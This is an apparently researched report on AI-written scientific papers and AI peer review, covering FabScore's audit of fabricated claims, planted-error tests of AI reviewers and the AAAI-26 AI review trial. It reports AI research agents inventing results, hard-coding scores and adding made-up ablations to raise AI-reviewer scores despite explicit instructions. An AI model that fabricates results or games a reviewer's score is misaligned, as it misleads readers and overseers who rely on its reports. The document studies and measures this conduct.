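In FabScore, the label "fabrication" does not imply intent. Across all the papers that Chen and colleagues checked, 1,174 claims were experiment fabrications. In 44.6% of these, the code replaced part of the experiment with a simulation or a fixed value, which is hard to do by accident. Another 24.0% came from a formula or metric that the code computed incorrectly, and 3.5% from other bugs. A careless human programmer could make either kind of mistake, but these mislead readers too.

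### What FabScore found

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 144 AI-written papers. These included all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones. The other 90 came from three automated research systems: the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent (which Chen had helped to develop) and FARS, from 2026.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
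|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

At least one fabrication was found in 38 of the 54 sampled conference papers, or 70.4%. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, but the conference rejected about four in five of its complete submissions. If the sampled papers are typical of their groups, the rate for the whole conference would be about 77%.

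The conference papers were more likely to contain a fabrication than those from any of the three automated systems, even though people had worked on most of them. One reason may be that they were more ambitious. The AI Scientist starts from working code and a fixed dataset, and FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers. At Agents4Science, authors could take on any question, including ones their AI could not program. In one rejected paper, the AI reported that its method for spotting anomalies in networks beat competing methods by 15 to 30% on real datasets. The code contained no such comparison, but it did contain a list of hard-coded scores and a comment explaining that the data were synthetic, "for demonstration".

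FARS had a rate of only 0.4%, so invented results are not inevitable in AI-written papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that its newer models and team of cooperating agents might explain the low rate, but they tested neither explanation.

### Whether accepted papers were more truthful

Fabrications appeared in 16 of 27 accepted papers and 22 of 27 rejected ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that fabrication is associated with rejection, but with so few papers, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

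The share of fabricated claims differs much more, at 11.7% in accepted papers and 53.6% in rejected ones. (The second figure is the highest of any source, although the text of *FABSCORE* names MLR-Agent as the highest.) But most claims in accepted papers were unverifiable, and only 19.8% passed, compared with 30.0% in rejected papers. Excluding the unverifiable claims, FabScore judged 37% fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, a smaller gap. A few papers with very large tables could also account for much of either figure, since the accepted papers contained about 90 claims each.

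Chen and colleagues did not compare papers with high and low AI scores. Acceptance is a rough substitute for a high score, because every accepted paper had an average AI score of at least 4.0 and the AI reviewers had eliminated about 85% of the rejected ones. Judging by acceptance, papers with high AI scores were probably somewhat more truthful, though some of the credit may belong to the human experts and organisers who also helped to choose the accepted papers. Even so, more than half of the accepted papers that came with code were not fully truthful.

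The AI scores and FabScore's verdicts are both available for individual submissions, so they could be compared. If GPT-5's scores were related to fabrication and Gemini's were not, that would help anyone choosing an AI reviewer.

### FabScore's own errors

Six people with AI research experience checked the claims that FabScore had flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each claim and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flagged claims, a precision of 98.6%. At that rate, about 14 of the 1,027 claims that FabScore flagged in the conference papers would be false alarms.

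The checkers saw FabScore's verdict and explanation while deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. But the explanations usually point to particular files or values, so a checker can look at, for example, a line of code that sets a success rate to 0.85 and see whether the accusation is right. A reviewer's opinion that a paper lacks rigour is much harder to confirm.

FabScore could also repeat the mistake about "gpt-5". Its instructions tell the agent to count a model name that has never existed as evidence of fabrication, but the agent can't recognise models newer than its training data unless it looks them up. About 45 of the 1,174 experiment fabrications involved a model or dataset that the agent considered unavailable. Some of those could be false alarms, though the human check suggests few are.

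Chen and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications FabScore misses, because finding every one in a paper by hand takes too much work, but their comparison of agents gives a rough idea. When they replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, it flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, and human checkers confirmed 270 as fabrications. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, the Claude Code version missed at least 128 of these, nearly half. Codex's other 67 flags were false accusations, mostly in cases where the evidence was too thin to decide. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code, which made fewer false accusations.

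The 70.4% figure is therefore more likely too low than too high, at least for papers with code. But it doesn't distinguish degrees of fabrication, so a paper with one number that doesn't match its logs counts the same as one whose results all came from a random number generator.

### What the AI reviewers noticed

To compare FabScore with the conference's reviewers, Chen and colleagues had a language model search the AI reviews of the same papers for any sign of concern about each of the 1,027 fabricated claims. The reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of them, or 13.8%.

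| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Questioned in an AI review | Share questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |

The reviewers did worst on the most common type of problem, where the code runs a different experiment from the one in the paper. The manuscript may contain no trace of the difference, while a made-up dataset or a wrong number is more likely to contradict something else in the text.

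The 142 questioned claims came up in 49 reviews. In 63.3% of these, the reviewer noticed that one part of the paper contradicted another. Most of the other reviews pointed to implausible numbers or a lack of quantitative evidence. Only two reviews mentioned a mismatch between the paper and its code.

Counting claims makes the reviewers look worse than counting papers does. A single script that fabricates results can fill a whole table, and the 38 papers with fabrications averaged 27 fabricated claims each. A reviewer who distrusted an experiment without discussing every number in its table may have received little credit. Each paper had three AI reviews, so the 49 reviews that doubted a fabricated result must cover at least 17 of the 38 papers.

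The comparison was also generous to the reviewers, because a review counted as catching a fabrication if it questioned the claim for any reason. A reviewer who called a fabricated result unconvincing because the dataset was small would probably have been credited. The 13.8% is a share of only the fabrications that FabScore found, and those it missed may have been the best hidden. Researchers who insert errors into papers themselves avoid this uncertainty, because they know how many they inserted.

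### Invented ablations in Jr. AI Scientist's papers

Jr. AI Scientist's builders compared three of its papers with the code and results. They could check the papers more thoroughly than an outsider because they had all the logs and knew the original methods. The three papers were newer than the three that Agents4Science had rejected, but the builders thought the conference's reviews mostly applied to them as well.

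The builders had accepted the AI reviewers' criticisms, such as that the gains were small and the comparisons too few. The reviewers' praise for the papers fits less well with what the builders found.

| What the AI reviewers praised in the submitted papers | What the builders found in the newer papers |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive ablation studies | Two of the three papers described additional experiments that never took place |
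| Technical soundness | One paper described a step that the code contained as an option but never used |
| Clear presentation | One paper left an important parameter unexplained, and two reported findings that their figures did not show |

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method at a time to measure how much each part contributes. Machine learning reviewers often ask for these studies. The builders found that invented results tended to appear in ablations and supplementary analyses, where readers are less alert than in the main results. The builders had explicitly told the system not to report experiments it hadn't done.

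The table shows that the reviewers could have praised invented ablations, but it doesn't prove that they did, since the builders checked different versions of the papers. The builders wrote that an AI reviewer that read only the text would have no way of knowing even if every ablation in a paper were invented.

AI reviews also led to fabricated results in Jr. AI Scientist, which revises each draft using comments from the AI reviewers developed for The AI Scientist, here running on GPT-4o. When a reviewer commented that the ablation studies were insufficient, the writing agent often added some that nobody had carried out, and the review score went up. The builders do not say how often this happened or how much the score rose, so the effect could be small. The agent had been asked to improve the paper but could not run new experiments at that stage, and the reviewer could not tell that the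 added studies were made up.

The builders told the agent in capital letters not to invent data, but that was not enough. Giving it a structured summary of every real experiment, with its settings and results, helped more. The agent still invented data, and the builders concluded that people have to check the papers.

This is a serious problem for any system that uses an AI reviewer's scores as a target. If the reviewer asks for more ablations and none were run, admitting this leaves the criticism standing, while inventing a table of results removes it. A system that keeps the highest-scoring draft will therefore tend to keep invented results, unless something other than the reviewer checks them against the logs.

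### A failed method that passed every check

The conference also accepted AI-written work that held up when people looked at its code. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by Trehan and Chopra, describes one such paper, the only one their system completed in four attempts. The system set out to test whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly, could serve as a warning sign of unsafe behaviour.

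The method did not work, so the system switched to investigating why. It found that models with thorough safety training refuse dangerous requests in nearly identical words each time. The measure treats such consistency as a sign that nothing is wrong, so better safety training made detection worse.

Trehan and Chopra describe the paper as a borderline acceptance that passed the conference's correctness checks and a code audit. Both the AI and the human reviewers accepted a well-executed negative result as a contribution, and the human reviewer said the paper identified "a clear and reproducible failure mode". This counts in the AI reviewers' favour, because reviewers tend to prefer methods that succeed. However, this is one paper, and the account comes from the people who built the system.

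The reviewers had no reason to know about the three attempts that didn't produce a paper. Those failures don't make the accepted paper less accurate, but anyone who judged the system by that paper alone would overestimate how reliably it does research.

### Reviewers that can open the code

Several groups have built AI systems that assess a paper together with its code and data. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes one for the social sciences, where published papers often come with a package of data and scripts. One agent sets up the software and plans the work. A second runs the scripts, editing them where necessary to save results that would otherwise appear only on a screen or deep in a log. A third scores how well the reproduced results match the published ones, and a fourth writes a report. The second agent's edits need checking because they could also change what the scripts calculate.

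People may still do this job at least as well as AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, a study accepted by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, teams assessed whether quantitative social science results could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that AI led, but not better than human-only teams.

These systems add evidence that a manuscript lacks, and would probably have caught many of the 885 fabrications that the Agents4Science reviewers missed. They test whether a paper describes its experiments truthfully, but are less useful for judging whether the experiments were any good, because an accurate description of bad code still matches the code.

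Jr. AI Scientist made an error of this kind repeatedly during development. One of its projects was about recognising images outside the categories a model knows. Researchers in this field conventionally feed the model batches of familiar images and then batches of unfamiliar ones. The system kept writing code that adjusted each image's score using the other images in its batch. Since every batch contained only one kind of image, the adjustment revealed which kind it was, and performance appeared to improve. An expert would notice this immediately, but a checker that compared the paper with the code would find that they matched.

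A reviewer who reran the code also wouldn't learn how many attempts came before the successful one, and Jr. AI Scientist can make up to 50. If each useless change had a 5% chance of appearing to help, and the attempts were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false success in 50. The final code would still reproduce the final number, so the reviewer would also need the logs of the failed attempts to find the problem.

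Checking code is also far more expensive than reading a manuscript. The Claude Code audit of submission 197 estimated that a full reproduction could cost hundreds of dollars in OpenAI model fees, whereas the 2024 version of the Automated Reviewer cost 25 to 50 cents per paper. FabScore ran its experiments on a server with a single high-end graphics processor and left claims unverified when the experiments would have taken too long. A conference the size of ICLR could perhaps afford to have an agent read every submission's code and rerun only the experiments that look suspicious.

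The bigger obstacle is that authors often don't supply what the agent needs. Chen and colleagues could use only 27 of the 48 accepted Agents4Science papers because the other 21 had no code available. Even in those 27, FabScore could neither verify nor refute about two-thirds of the claims. Some authors have good reasons for withholding material, such as patient privacy.

FabScore never counts missing code as fabrication. This is fair to honest authors, but if a conference used such a tool to reject papers, authors with something to hide could easily avoid a bad verdict by leaving out their code or logs. To counter this, the conference would have to require code and logs from everyone who could provide them, and report the proportion of each paper's claims that can't be verified next to the proportion that are fabricated.

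## Planted errors: how many flaws AI reviewers find

Adding errors to sound papers and counting how many an AI reviewer points out measures its detection rate more directly than checking papers against their code. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did this in fields ranging from machine learning to psychology. The share of planted errors caught by the best reviewer ranged from 27% to 81% across the studies. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the errors and how many comments they let a reviewer make.

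### How a planted-error test works

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, altered a paper on analysing gravitational waves. In the original, the method was claimed to be about 200 times faster than the standard one, cutting the computing time from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy changes the 4 minutes to 6. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, so a method 200 times faster would take 3.9 minutes, which matches the original figure. At 6 minutes, the method would be only 130 times faster.

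An AI reviewer detects this error if it objects that the times don't match the claimed speed-up. A vague request for more detail about computing costs doesn't count. In a separate run, the reviewer also reads the original paper, known as the clean copy. It raises a false alarm if it complains there that going from 13 hours to 4 minutes doesn't fit a factor of 200. Clean copies help identify a reviewer that objects to every number. A clean copy may contain real mistakes, so someone has to judge whether each complaint about it is true.

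In most of these studies, a language model writes the errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had a model list a paper's main claims and then rewrite one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. Zubeldia and colleagues asked a model for errors of a specified type and severity, and used software to reject any edit that stopped the paper from compiling or changed its citations.

Some planted errors aren't actually errors, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%. Xi and colleagues examined 118 of theirs by hand and judged 110 to be valid. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, checked 40 and found that 33 were valid, 2 weren't errors and 5 were unclear.

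A language model also usually decides whether a review has found the error, and the rules differ between studies. In Xi and colleagues' test, the reviewer lists up to ten suspicious passages and only has to quote the right one, without explaining the error. Nguyen and colleagues also required an explanation that matched the planted error. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, had AI reviewers write complete reviews and counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. They checked 50 of the judging model's decisions against human judgments and found that 88% of the detections it had credited were genuine. The rest were related but general remarks, such as a request to discuss how widely the results apply.

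### Detection rates from 2025 to 2026

Xi and colleagues planted errors in papers accepted at ICML 2025, producing 713 altered papers with one error each. They told five models to look for errors, which is easier than writing a whole review. GPT-5 did best. Its ten suggestions included the planted error 39.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst. The models' top suggestion identified the planted error only 5% to 9% of the time.

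Fang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on three altered versions of each of 115 papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. One version changed a result so that it contradicted the conclusion, one changed a conclusion so that it no longer followed from the result, and one exaggerated a finding. Their own system, ProReviewer, had the highest detection rate, 27%. It reads a paper section by section, updating a log of the authors' claims and its own open questions. A retrained version of DeepReviewer, which the builders of Jr. AI Scientist had used to score their papers, caught 5%.

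The reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2, the 2025 version of Sakana AI's system, caught 21% of the planted errors. Fang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. The current Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini and might do better or worse. If it does about the same, it misses about four in five of these errors, even though it matches conference decisions as well as a human committee does.

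Nguyen and colleagues reported much higher rates on 24 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when they simply asked it to review the paper, and 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught 26.5%.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 and Reviewer3 caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

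Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested how well twelve reviewers found them. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions between sections, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and downloads cited papers, did best on the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions did best on the machine-learning papers. Two small open models that their developers had trained to review papers caught almost nothing.

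| Study | Altered papers | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate | Best reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 19.8% | 39.1% | GPT-5 |
| Fang and colleagues | Machine learning and language processing | 2% | 27% | ProReviewer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 12.3% | 71.6% | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
| Litvak | Psychology | 30% | 71% | GPT-5.5 |
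| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 1.1% | 70.6% | Skepthical |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 1.7% | 81.1% | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions |

Three of the five teams tested a system from their own laboratory (ProReviewer, OpenAIReview and Skepthical), and each of these systems came first or second. They may all be good, but their builders also chose the errors and the scoring rules. Other results agree well across studies. Reviewer3 caught 26.5% of the errors in one test and 30% in another. GPT-5.5, given a simple request for a review, caught 59.8% in Nguyen and colleagues' test, and 60.5% and 63.9% in Zubeldia and colleagues'.

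### Why the rates differ so much

The researchers decide how hard the planted errors are. Xi and colleagues had models write errors into papers, then discarded every error that a fresh copy of the same model could find in the altered paper. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and only 468 remained after all the filters. GPT-5's detection rate of 39.1% therefore applies to errors selected for being hard to find, and it would have caught a much larger share of the original set. Models found nearly every error in Litvak's first batch, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information from the papers. The detection rates in these studies don't show how likely a reviewer is to catch a mistake in an ordinary paper.

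The number of suggestions matters nearly as much. In Xi and colleagues' test, GPT-5's rate was 9.0% with one suggestion, 19.2% with three, 30.0% with six and 39.1% with ten. The rate was still rising at the limit of ten, so a higher limit would probably have raised it further. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically offered only four suggestions, and its rate stopped rising at about four.

Some of OpenAIReview's advantage probably comes from making more comments. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the systems on past ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and on the weaker ones GPT-5.5 made about 7 comments per paper with a single prompt and 22 as part of OpenAIReview. Reviewer3 is designed to report only a few important issues, so it might detect a flipped sign but omit it as too minor, which is sometimes the right decision. ProReviewer also logged some planted errors but left them out of its review.

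An AI reviewer that makes more comments doesn't always catch more errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 70 comments per paper without extended reasoning and caught 66 errors. With extended reasoning, it made about 51 comments per paper and caught 71 errors.

The number of errors an AI reviewer finds can depend heavily on the model. Zubeldia and colleagues asked three models for referee reports on the astrophysics papers, using the same one-sentence prompt. GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. When they replaced that prompt with 978 lines of instructions, Gemini's rate rose to 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed.

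Giving a model tools did little unless the instructions made it use them. Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code could execute programs and download papers. With the one-sentence request, it reviewed the astrophysics papers without running any code and caught 28.8% of the errors, fewer than the same model without tools. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' calculations but didn't open any of the papers they cited, and it caught 61.0% of the errors, including 91.1% of the numerical ones.

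Different models also miss different errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, while the best single model caught 71.6%. Litvak caught 91 out of 100 by pooling the general-purpose models, and 93 by adding Reviewer3 and Refine.ink, a commercial tool that costs about $50 per paper. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the Automated Reviewer, which merges five reviews by one model, may miss errors that a mix of models would catch.

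Pooling also multiplies the work of checking. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates. Someone would have to sort through them all to find the 93 errors.

### Which errors stay hard

Nguyen and colleagues broke down their detection rates by type of error.

| Planted error | Example | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
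|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | Reversing cause and effect | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | Dropping a condition that a theorem needs | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | Assuming the conclusion in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | Turning a plus into a minus | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the small changes, which should be the easiest to find because a careful reader can catch them within one equation. OpenAIReview's running summary helped find errors in arguments that span several paragraphs, but it gave almost no help with wrong symbols. Some of the misses may not be real failures, because the doubtful cases in the hand check were concentrated among numerical changes and claims about data. Zubeldia and colleagues found higher detection rates for mathematical errors. GPT-5.5 with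 detailed instructions caught 75.6% of them in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning, but a third of those errors were designed to be blatant.

Exaggeration is hard to detect too. In Fang and colleagues' test, the reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2 caught 26% of altered results and 27% of altered conclusions, but only 9% of exaggerated findings. An altered result contradicts something else in the paper, whereas an exaggerated finding only goes further than the evidence, which is common in papers. ProReviewer caught 24% of the exaggerations. Most of its misses involved mismatched numbers or claims that got the direction of cause and effect wrong.

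Errors in describing other people's work are hard to catch because the evidence is outside the paper. One astrophysics paper in Zubeldia and colleagues' test quotes an earlier estimate that 14.3% of a certain group of stars have a type of giant planet called a cold Jupiter. The altered copy gives 16.5%. Both numbers are plausible, and the surest way to tell which is right is to open the cited paper. Skepthical, the only system that always opens cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical checks at most 13 statements per paper, which probably explains some of its misses.

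On the machine-learning papers, three reviewers that didn't look anything up caught 58% to 60% of the citation errors, slightly more than Skepthical's 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because the models know that literature better. They also found that more of the machine-learning errors, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, could be caught with only general knowledge of the field.

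The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their pre-registration, a plan they had published before collecting the data. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, and a careful reviewer would ask about it. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to compare the paper with what a good paper would contain, because an omission doesn't make any sentence wrong. The systems did better on contradictions. In AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark that Litvak mentions, models struggled to identify deleted text even when they had both versions of a document.

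### False alarms

Only Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies. They had a model pick out each reviewer's definite criticisms of the 15 clean papers in each field, then used software and panels of other models to judge whether each criticism was true. Their false alarm rate, which they call the false-positive rate, is the share of those criticisms that were clearly false. It is unrelated to the false acceptance rate in the earlier sections, which concerns decisions about whole papers.

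On astrophysics papers, every reviewer except the two small open models had a false-criticism rate below 9%. On machine learning papers, the three models with the long instructions had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%, and the other six were below 10%. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning. Its astrophysics rate amounts to about 3 false criticisms out of 106, or one for every five papers, which an author could easily put up with.

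The false alarm rate can mislead when the number of criticisms changes. On the machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 criticisms were false with the one-sentence request, and 9 of 69 were false with the long instructions. Its false alarm rate therefore rose from 9% to 13%, although it made fewer false alarms. Its detection rate also rose, from 63.9% to 81.1%, so with the long instructions it both found more of the errors and made fewer false criticisms.

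Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable, so they most need checking. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Mathematical complaints made up half of all false alarms.

These rates are probably too low, because Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear mistakes as false and put ambiguous criticisms in a separate category. The models judging the general criticisms also agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for judging whether a review had found a planted error. The comparison also favours Skepthical, because its own mathematics module judged whether every reviewer's mathematical complaints were false, and the module could repeat its reviewing mistakes when judging.

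The other studies offer only indirect evidence. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and let users vote on its comments. Users upvoted 407 comments and downvoted 283, and a model attributed 109 of the downvotes to false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, and an author may downvote a criticism because it is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues' test on past conference papers suggests that the number of comments partly reflects a paper's quality. They paired highly regarded papers with weak ones, using citations, awards and review scores to tell them apart, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview made more comments on the weak paper 83% of the time. Separating ordinary accepted papers from ordinary rejected ones is harder, and the Automated Reviewer did so correctly about two times in three. The highly regarded papers still received about 16 comments each, compared with 22 for the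 weak ones. Some of those 16 must be valid, but an editor who treated each one as a reason for rejection would reject highly regarded papers too.

AI reviewers can also misread papers. Fang and colleagues checked 172 log entries that ProReviewer cited in its reviews and found that 22 misrepresented the paper. ProReviewer sometimes took a number from the wrong row or column of a complicated table, or added an explanation that wasn't in the paper.

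### How human reviewers would do

None of the five studies gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so it isn't clear whether catching 71% of the planted errors is better or worse than an expert would do. Xi and colleagues say that expert reviewers in controlled experiments have missed major errors and still recommended acceptance, but they don't give a rate. Human reviewers probably catch well under 100% of errors, so an AI reviewer that misses three in ten could still be an improvement.

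A fair comparison would also have to allow for human reviewers leaving out problems they notice. A reviewer who notices eight may write about only the three that matter most, and would score badly on a test that counts everything. Some of the planted errors are trivial, and many good reviewers would ignore them. For example, Zubeldia and colleagues' subtle "general" errors include writing "affect" for "effect" and breaking a reference to a section.

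Nguyen and colleagues compared the criticisms that people and AI systems made of 70 real conference papers. On average, human reviewers commented on about 16 paragraphs of a paper. Three AI systems together commented on 7 of those and on about 15 others. People wrote only 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about novelty and other features of the whole paper. Planted errors test the detailed checking that AI systems do most, so these tests probably overstate how well AI systems review papers in general.

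### What carries over to AI-written papers

The altered papers came from conferences, preprint servers and other public archives, and people presumably wrote most of them. AI-written papers contain many of the same mistakes, such as numbers in the text that don't match a table. The best reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' test caught about nine in ten numerical errors, so a current system would have a good chance of catching the false "3.3% improvement" that the 2024 reviewer missed.

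Invented experiments can be harder to detect than planted errors, which usually contradict something else in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues changed 4 minutes to 6 but left the speed-up factor of 200 in place. An AI author that made up the 6 minutes would probably have calculated a matching speed-up of 130, so the paper would have been consistent. That helps explain why the AI reviewers at Agents4Science questioned only about one in ten invented results, although they also ran on older models than the best reviewers in the latest planted-error tests.

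The citation errors in astrophysics are probably the closest match, since the evidence against them is also outside the manuscript. Most reviewers missed at least three-quarters of them, but the one that always opened the cited papers did much better.

Planted errors could also be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Each is placed in an otherwise sound paper, whereas one faulty script can produce every result in an AI-written paper. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the models writing the errors may share tendencies with the models looking for them, so the tests could favour mistakes that language models are more likely to detect.

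The most important limitation, according to Litvak, is that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of contradictions and 10% of invented experiments. If the two are equally common, it catches 40% of all errors. If 80% of errors are invented experiments, it catches 22%. FabScore's results suggest that AI-written papers often don't match their code, so the detection rates in these five studies are probably higher than reviewers would achieve on such papers.

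Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting an error in an experiment's code, rerunning the experiment and having an AI author write up the results. The manuscript would then be internally consistent, like a paper with a real bug. They could also measure how much the code helps reviewers by giving all of them the manuscript but only some of them the code.

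## AI and human reviews compared side by side in 2026

The planted-error studies did not include human reviewers, but three studies from April and May 2026 did. Authors and reviewers at the AAAI-26 conference rated AI and human reviews in a survey. Scientists rated individual AI and human criticisms of papers from the Nature family of journals. In a much smaller test, AI reviewers decided which of 37 machine-written papers to accept, and human experts then reviewed the accepted ones. The AI reviewers did well in the survey and in the ratings of individual criticisms, but the experts thought poorly of the papers the AI reviewers had accepted.

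### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave a clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. The AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and did not replace a human reviewer. It contained no score or recommendation. Senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers advanced to the second round, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

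The system ran on GPT-5. It read each paper both as a PDF and as a text file with the equations and tables written out, because the model had misread notation and tables in early trials with the PDF alone. It examined the paper in five stages: "story" (whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code when checking the evaluations and mathematics, and search the web when assessing significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and wrote a final version.

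Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated credits to cover this. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Invented references are common in AI-written papers but were rare in these reviews. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 references, the organisers found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

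### What authors and reviewers thought of them

The survey asked people to rate, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with statements about a particular review, such as that it "accurately identified technical errors". AI reviews had better average ratings than human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

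Over half of the respondents (53.9%) found the AI reviews useful, and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. Most of the new concerns may have been minor, or the reviewers may have already made up their minds.

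Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, but only 2,009 were about AI reviews. Of those, 575 came from authors, or one for every 40 AI reviews. Responding was voluntary, so people with strong feelings either way were probably more likely to reply.

The averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. Suppose authors, whose own work is at stake, rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1. AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, although neither group preferred either kind. The mix can't explain the whole preference, because Biswas and colleagues also compared the groups separately and found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But it makes the size of the combined gaps hard to interpret.

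Even a representative survey would measure authors' opinions of the reviews, not the reviews' accuracy. When authors agreed that a review had identified technical errors in their paper, nobody checked whether the errors were there. Authors may also have been kinder to a review that could not get their paper rejected with a low score. Everyone knew which review was the AI's, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings.

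The written comments are more specific about faults. Biswas and colleagues had a language model sort 320 of them by theme. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. People also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow grasp of the research area. Some objected on principle or worried that authors would start writing to suit the AI.

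### A planted-error test of the AAAI system

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on planted errors, which is a better test of accuracy than the survey. They made 783 altered versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference and compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. Two people independently checked 35 of the errors to see whether a reviewer should mention them.

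| What the planted error affects | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system | Errors both checkers called valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The five stages clearly helped, most of all with the story. The system was weakest on significance, which matches the survey's main complaint. The significance row should be read with caution, though, because the checkers agreed that only three of the seven errors they looked at were worth raising. A good reviewer might have noticed some of the others and left them out.

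The significance stage caught 53.3% of the significance errors, but the finished review mentioned only 44.8%. The system therefore lost some of the problems it had found when it put the review together. Biswas and colleagues did not run the system on clean copies, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Rating criticisms one at a time

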